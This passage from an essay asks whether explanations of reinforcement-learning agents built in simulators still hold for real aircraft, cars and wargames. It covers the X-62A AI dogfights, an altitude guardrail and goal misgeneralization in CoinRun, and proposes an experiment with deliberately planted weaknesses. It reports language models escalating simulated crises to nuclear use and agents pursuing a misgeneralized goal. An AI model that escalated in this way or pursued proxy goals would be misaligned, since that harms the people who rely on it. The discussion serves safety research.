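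In 2023 the agents flew dogfights against human-piloted F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet of them at 1,200 miles per hour. Chase Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during these fights. This is good evidence that the agents could fly safely under the test conditions, but it does not show whether they chose their manoeuvres for the reasons inferred from the simulator.

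The software was also changing quickly. Kohler counts over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team can update agents using flight data and fly them again within hours. An explanation of one version may be out of date by the next flight, so engineers would need to recheck it after each update.

The agents' sensor data also differed from what they would have in combat. Daigle (2024) reports that both the X-62A and the piloted F-16 carried equipment that supplied precise position data, which a real enemy would not provide. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A for lacking real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents.

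The criticism about sensors is now partly out of date. In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept airborne targets (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports a total of 27 intercepts over eight flights. An explanation based on exact positions may not apply to an agent that works from infrared data.

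Human opponents can also change their tactics once they have flown against an agent. The people using the explanations may differ too. Most participants in the studies of explanations could watch clips at a desk, while a pilot may have seconds to react. ACE measured pilots' trust separately, partly through sensors that recorded their physical responses in training jets. Those recordings could show whether a pilot relaxed, but not whether the pilot understood the agent.

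Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI systems, with combat beyond visual range as the next step. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. The aircraft will support a programme on combat beyond visual range with several agents, and the programme's manager said "many hard questions remain". More of the relevant information is hidden in combat beyond visual range, so an explanation based on a single moment is likely to leave out more.

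These accounts describe safety pilots, operating limits and trust measurements, but no explanations of the agents' decisions. Some safeguards do not need any. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) tested a system on the X-62A that alters commands which would take the aircraft outside set limits. It uses control barrier functions, a standard technique. A simplified version for a minimum altitude is

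dh/dt ≥ −αh

where h is the height above the minimum and α sets how cautious the system is. With α at 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 30 metres per second when it is 300 metres above the limit, but at only 5 metres per second when it is 50 metres above. If a command would break the rule, the system replaces it with a permitted one close to it.

In September 2024 the system passed all 14 test points, including one in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so the tests do not show how the system would work with a learned agent. The rule can faithfully explain why the system overrode a command, but not why an agent commanded a dive.

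### Wargames played by language models

Researchers also use language models as players in simulated international crises, where an explanation of the players' behaviour could influence policy. Stanford HAI reports that all five models in one study escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), two nuclear-armed states avoided war until the researchers gave one of them the explicit objective of settling a border dispute on its own terms. The players then used nuclear weapons. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. Some analysts attribute the escalation to the models' training data. League and Dawson suggest that the games' objectives are responsible, but say they ran too few games to settle the matter. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so an explanation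 that seems to describe the model may instead describe the game. One safeguard is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) proposes a template for systems of several AI agents that lists the hazard, the claims, the evidence, what could defeat the claims, and what to monitor. It argues that the test procedure carries over to a new setting but benchmark results do not, so people must run the tests again there. The same requirement would suit wargames whose results inform policy.

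### Varied simulators and recorded data

Optimists can reply that developers should train agents in more varied simulators, then check the explanations on recorded real data. The evidence for varied training is fairly strong. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread across the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. XFD trained only in simulation and still drove almost as far on real roads.

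But the simulator has to vary the right things. The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 different levels, but this did not help because the coin was at the end of every level. Yao and colleagues' second policy, which was trained with random changes to the images, got only about a third as far as XFD on real roads.

XFD uses explanations to decide which parts of an image to vary. A saliency map of an already trained policy shows which parts seem to matter for driving, and XFD changes the rest more strongly. This could be a practical use for explanations, although a wrong map would protect the wrong parts. The published comparison does not include a version of XFD that makes the same kind of changes without the maps, so it cannot show how much the maps contributed.

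Checking explanations on real recordings takes little effort and catches some errors. Engineers can run the agent on each recorded observation, make new saliency maps and see whether the explanation found in the simulator predicts the agent's action. If the explanation is wrong in 1% of situations, checking 300 independent situations gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Frames from the same few seconds of flight are not independent, so the check could require recordings of hundreds of separate encounters.

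Recordings also contain only past events, so they are unlikely to include an opponent's new tactic. In ordinary flights, two possible goals may lead to the same actions, as they did in CoinRun's training levels. To tell which goal the agent has, someone then has to set up a real situation in which the goals lead to different actions.

### Testing explanations in both settings

A decisive experiment could use two robot cars playing the pursuit game on miniature roads, where researchers can change the real scene by hand. They would train about 20 chasers in simulators with different amounts of variety. Some chasers would have a planted weakness, such as relying on a coloured sign that in the simulator always stands beside the runner's escape route. The experiment would then proceed as follows:

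1. Researchers produce explanations of each chaser from the simulator alone and leave them unchanged.
2. They set up matching situations in the simulator and on the real roads, then make the same changes in both, such as moving the sign, covering a lane marking or replacing the other driver.
3. People predict the chaser's actions in both settings. One group has the explanations, one has nothing, and one can run the chaser in the simulator before answering.
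4. Researchers calculate the normalised simulatability gain for each chaser in each setting.

The group with the simulator is essential because people may not need an explanation if they can predict the agent's behaviour just as well by running it in the simulator.

An explanation with a gain of 0.40 in simulation and 0.35 on the road would have transferred well, while one whose gain fell to 0.05 would describe little more than the simulated agent. Researchers could also measure whether the chasers with the most helpful explanations in simulation also have the most helpful ones on the road. Robotics has a similar measure for performance, the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, which *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (2021) describes as measuring how well a simulator predicts real results.

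To test the optimists' reply, the researchers would then revise the explanations using an hour of recorded driving and repeat the predictions in new situations. If the revised explanations predicted better only in situations like those recorded, the real data would have corrected the explanations for those situations without showing what the chaser does in others.
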